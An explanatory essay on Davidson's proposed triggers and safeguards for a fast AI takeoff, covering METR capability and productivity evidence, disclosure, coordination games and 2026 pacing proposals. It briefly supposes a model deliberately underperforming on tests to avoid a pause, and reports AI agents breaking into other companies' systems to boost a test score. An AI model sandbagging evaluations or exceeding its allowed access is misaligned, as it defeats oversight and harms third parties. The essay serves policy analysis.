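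### What AI can do without researchers

AI is further from the task trigger. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In its original measurements, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

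Models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found a similar limit in real research, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

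The companies' own figures show how quickly this is changing. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take employees days. These figures don't show how difficult the work was. If AI took over the easiest quarter first, the next quarter may take longer. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI can do many difficult research tasks but not yet the wide range that Davidson's trigger requires.

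Tests also become less informative as models improve. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do, and it has since added harder ones. A model that passes every task in an easy set may appear to have met the task trigger when it has not. Scores near the maximum can't rise much further, so they may not reveal an acceleration that the speed trigger should catch.

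A model may also be more capable than it appears in tests. James Tillman of Forethought (2026) argues that some models keep improving when given far more computation for a task than they used on almost any task in training. A company might find it worthwhile to use 100 or 10,000 times as much computation on an important research problem, so a test with an ordinary amount could badly underestimate what the model can do.

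A model that recognised a test might also do badly on purpose, for instance to avoid a pause. Davidson's other measurements offer some protection against this, because software progress would still speed up if the model used its hidden abilities in everyday research. If it held back there too, it would not yet be speeding up progress.

### How much AI helps researchers

Staff productivity is the hardest of Davidson's three measurements to interpret. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started another trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Programmers from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

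METR considers the later results unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

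Davidson's plan to settle ambiguous cases with trials could still work. A company could compare employees who have the new model with colleagues using the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI. It could also choose the tasks itself. METR's trials involved open-source programmers, whose results may not apply to researchers at AI companies.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but they depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work, the median respondent reported that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people in past studies had overestimated the benefits. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly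 because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Output figures also need interpretation. Anthropic's contributors were producing on average eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) modelled the effect on their research as a whole. In the simplest such model, an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output 2.8-fold if coding used to take half their time, and 1.7-fold if it took a quarter.

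Cotra infers a much larger effect from the pace of progress. If software is improving two to three times as fast, and researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when progress is fast. She means that each researcher works as though they had ten days for every ordinary day, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic employees informally report a 12-fold gain. Estimates for one company in one year therefore range from less than 2 to 12, which is too wide to settle an ambiguous case.

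### What the speed-up implies

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips.

Davidson was most surprised by how much extra research labour came from a fairly modest improvement in AI's abilities. The speed-up also counts against the most extreme view of chip scarcity, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. But it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would eventually limit progress to several times today's pace. Progress could also slow if the supply of chips stopped growing, because some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted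 its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson is still unsure whether bottlenecks will slow progress.

### Who can see the data

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny notes that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the main thing Davidson's speed trigger measures. Outsiders have to infer this progress from benchmark scores. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and making AI more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

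Evidence from released models alone can be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Even specialists underestimated it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

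In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), about how far AI could improve its own software, Davidson and Tillman discussed the case for making such data public. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants governments to require disclosure. It recommends placing auditors inside the leading companies and making those companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI influences high-stakes research decisions.

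Companies could publish most of these figures without explaining how their algorithms work, which should reduce the risk of helping competitors. The figures would still show competitors how far behind they were, and might make them hurry. But Davidson worried in 2023 that companies would hurry anyway if they had to guess.

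## What Davidson says should be prepared in advance

Davidson's central recommendation is to slow AI development near human level, which would give researchers time to test alignment methods. He wants companies to agree, before AI reaches that stage, on how to slow down and how to check that the others are doing so.

### Why companies cannot leave the agreement until takeoff

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson imagined that a company could make its AI 10 or 100 times as smart in six months. Its rivals would have to be very confident that it was not doing so before they felt comfortable slowing down. Rodriguez said that a company that learns three months into a ten-year race that a rival has broken an agreement can still catch up, but has no hope if the race lasts only six months. In the shorter race, a company might therefore refuse to make the agreement, or secretly keep working in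 case the others did.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone races than if everyone holds back. Davidson hoped to turn it into a repeated one, in which companies can see how the others behaved last time, so a company that cheats one week loses the others' cooperation the next. He suggested finding ways for companies to check on one another every week.

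An invented example shows why frequent checks help. Suppose a company that cheats gains a fixed amount every week until the others notice. After that everyone races, and the cheater loses a fixed amount every week until takeoff ends. If takeoff lasts 26 weeks and companies check on each other every 13 weeks, the cheater can get 13 weeks of gains and 13 of losses, so cheating is worthwhile whenever the weekly gain is larger than the weekly loss. With weekly checks, the cheater gets one week of gains and 25 of losses, so the weekly gain would have to be more than 25 times the weekly loss for cheating to be worthwhile. In a ten-year takeoff, checks every 13 weeks would deter cheating even better, because the weekly gain would have to be more than 39 times the weekly loss.

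Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, however. A standard result in game theory is that cooperation can unravel if the players know which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, and so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it. Retaliation also stops working once a company's lead is too large for the others to catch up. Companies would have to discover cheating before then, but the cheating would probably involve software, which outsiders can hardly see.

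In his talk at Anthropic, Davidson described two other ways a slowdown could fail. A company might be so excited about rapid progress that it ignored the danger, or someone might steal a company's AI and use it to race ahead. Companies therefore have to worry about their rivals' security as well as their intentions.

### The protective measures

Davidson wants a company to have six protective measures in place by the time it meets either the speed trigger or the task trigger. The first is outside oversight, which would require a widely respected third party, acting in the public interest, to approve the company's highest-stakes decisions. His example was a US government agency that watches for dangerously fast progress. If OpenAI needed this agency's approval, Anthropic would no longer have to fear that OpenAI was about to surge ahead. Outside approval would also give private companies less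 control over the pace of progress, which Davidson thinks they should not decide alone. But a US agency could not offer the same reassurance about companies in China.

The second measure is security strong enough to keep out foreign governments. A state that stole an AI capable of speeding up AI research could advance recklessly, which would make it much harder for everyone else to pause. To stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, companies should also use alignment techniques, restrict what their AI can access, and have humans monitor it.

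Davidson also wants companies to promise to use their abundant AI labour to reduce risks rather than to make AI more capable. He thinks the outcome of the transition depends heavily on how the leading companies divide this labour, and a promise would show rivals that a company was behaving responsibly. The fifth measure is to track the pace of AI progress better than companies did in 2023.

The last measure is a speed limit on AI progress, though Davidson had no strong view on what the limit should be. He asked each company to state in its safety policy how fast it could safely advance with its existing safeguards, and to let outsiders criticise the answer. The company could raise its limit as its safeguards improved. He thought no company in 2023 was ready for progress at ten times the usual pace.

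If a company meets a trigger before it has these measures, Davidson says it should pause until it has them. This rewards companies that prepare early, since they can continue. But a company cannot create all the measures by itself. If no suitable body exists to approve its decisions, it would have to wait for a government to set one up. Davidson also didn't define how good each safeguard must be, so a company under commercial pressure would judge its own readiness. Anthropic has probably already met the speed trigger.

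### Why Davidson favours delay over a permanent ban

Davidson thinks that governments can delay AGI but probably cannot prevent it forever. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he supposed that it would at first cost $1 trillion to train AGI and begin using it to build robots and better AI. Few countries or companies could afford that, so the world might persuade those few to be cautious. But better chips and algorithms would reduce the price to $100 billion, then $10 billion, and eventually perhaps $10 million. A permanent ban would have to restrain more and more people, who might all want AGI for things like curing diseases or gaining military power.

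Rodriguez suggested nuclear power as an example of a valuable technology the world had largely declined to use. Davidson replied that countries could use other sources of energy instead, but would have no substitute for AGI. He said regulation had made nuclear power more expensive, while AGI would quickly get cheaper. France had adopted nuclear power without doing dramatically better than its neighbours, but a country that used AI to advance technology 30 times faster would pull far ahead within a few years. He added that the United States had invested heavily in nuclear weapons despite the danger, because no other technology could replace them.

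Davidson hoped that safety requirements might make AGI 10 or 100 times as expensive to develop, though he called this a big ask. Judging by the rates of progress he assumed in 2023 for takeoff, better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset a 100-fold increase in about eight years. If algorithms double in efficiency every six months, as he later assumed for language models, this would take less than three years. Regulators would have to keep tightening the requirements to maintain the delay.

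He also doubted that a permanent ban would be desirable. If developers had done everything they could to make AI safe and every test suggested it was safe, a ban would still leave millions of people a year to die of diseases that AI might help cure.

### Which preparations can wait for better AI

Much of this preparation may seem premature if AI will soon be better than people at research and planning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson's Forethought colleagues MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine this objection and agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, extra spending on searching for drugs by hand will matter only until that AI arrives.

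Other problems will arise before AI can solve them. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not simply restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Some solutions also take years, no matter how good the technology is. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their positions for several years, so those in charge when a fast takeoff begins may still be in charge when it ends.

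MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whereas a country that had already built it would have no reason to share.

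This argument supports some of Davidson's measures more than others. Companies will accept outside oversight more readily before one of them pulls ahead, and a government may need years to create the body that provides it. Companies must secure their AI before it is worth stealing. Safeguards against misaligned AI are harder to finish in advance, because researchers need to test them on advanced systems. Davidson's promise about AI labour itself leaves part of the work to later AI. Companies need to decide early how much of that labour they will devote to safety, because the temptation to use it for faster progress will grow.

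Early work can also make AI help available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting the data needed to train AI for particular problems and changing procurement rules that could stop officials from using it. They think getting such help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful during very rapid progress.

### What AI companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Davidson had called for advance coordination three years earlier, and the signatories thought the world still lacked the tools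 for it.

By then, OpenAI had had what looks like a warning shot. A swarm of its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He also said developers might have to control the pace of AI to give society time to prepare for its new abilities.

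Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the agents could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Davidson had wanted developers to save the slowdown for AI near human level for much the same reason.

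Amodei proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He described them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Of all the 2026 measures, this comes closest to the frequent checks that Davidson wanted. But evaluators who can only observe and report have less power than the outside body Davidson proposed, whose approval companies would need. They may also do little to reassure rivals if a company can remove the most informative evidence from their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

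Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November by outlining a law that would require embedded evaluators at every leading AI company. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would give outsiders the kind of authority that Davidson's first measure calls for. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The waiting period is a speed limit in Davidson's sense, though it slows only the progress that comes from using the newest AI. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

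On the same day, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Davidson's speed limits would also rise as safeguards improved, but they restrict how fast AI advances rather than how capable it may become. A capability limit would still work if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, provided companies tested for the jump before using the model.

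### How much time one company can buy

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve its security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Like Davidson's conditional pause, the delay held back a more powerful model until better safeguards were ready. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has met it.

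Outsiders also had trouble judging how much the company had given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer, if Anthropic let them publish it.

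Even a genuine delay of this kind may do little to postpone dangerous AI, because research continues during the delay and the company can start the later training run with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

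Waiting to use each new model for research makes a bigger difference, because the delay recurs throughout takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence. The table shows their results in the last column, alongside Lifland's median estimates for two earlier stages.

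| Wait after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None of these waits would give the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Even if the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait almost six months after every new model to gain one year. The estimates depend on a model of takeoff that nobody can yet test, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain.

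Some critics think the whole approach is too timid. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the 14-day wait was like slowing to 85 when the driver needed to stop.

Lifland agrees that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, even with AI helping on safety. The United States could not take that long alone without losing its lead. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown, for instance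 one like the group's "Plan A". If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of ability without better safeguards, while Lifland prefers to cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. A cap might be easier to verify, because companies can already estimate how many chips their rivals have. Inspectors would still need to check that a company was not doing research on chips it claimed were serving customers.

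The small effect of a single company's delay supports Davidson's argument for coordination, but it is a problem for his conditional pause. A company that stops alone gives the world little extra time and may let a less careful rival take the lead, though it can still make its own AI safer. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, the improvement could last throughout takeoff. Estimates of how many days the delay adds leave out that benefit. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.
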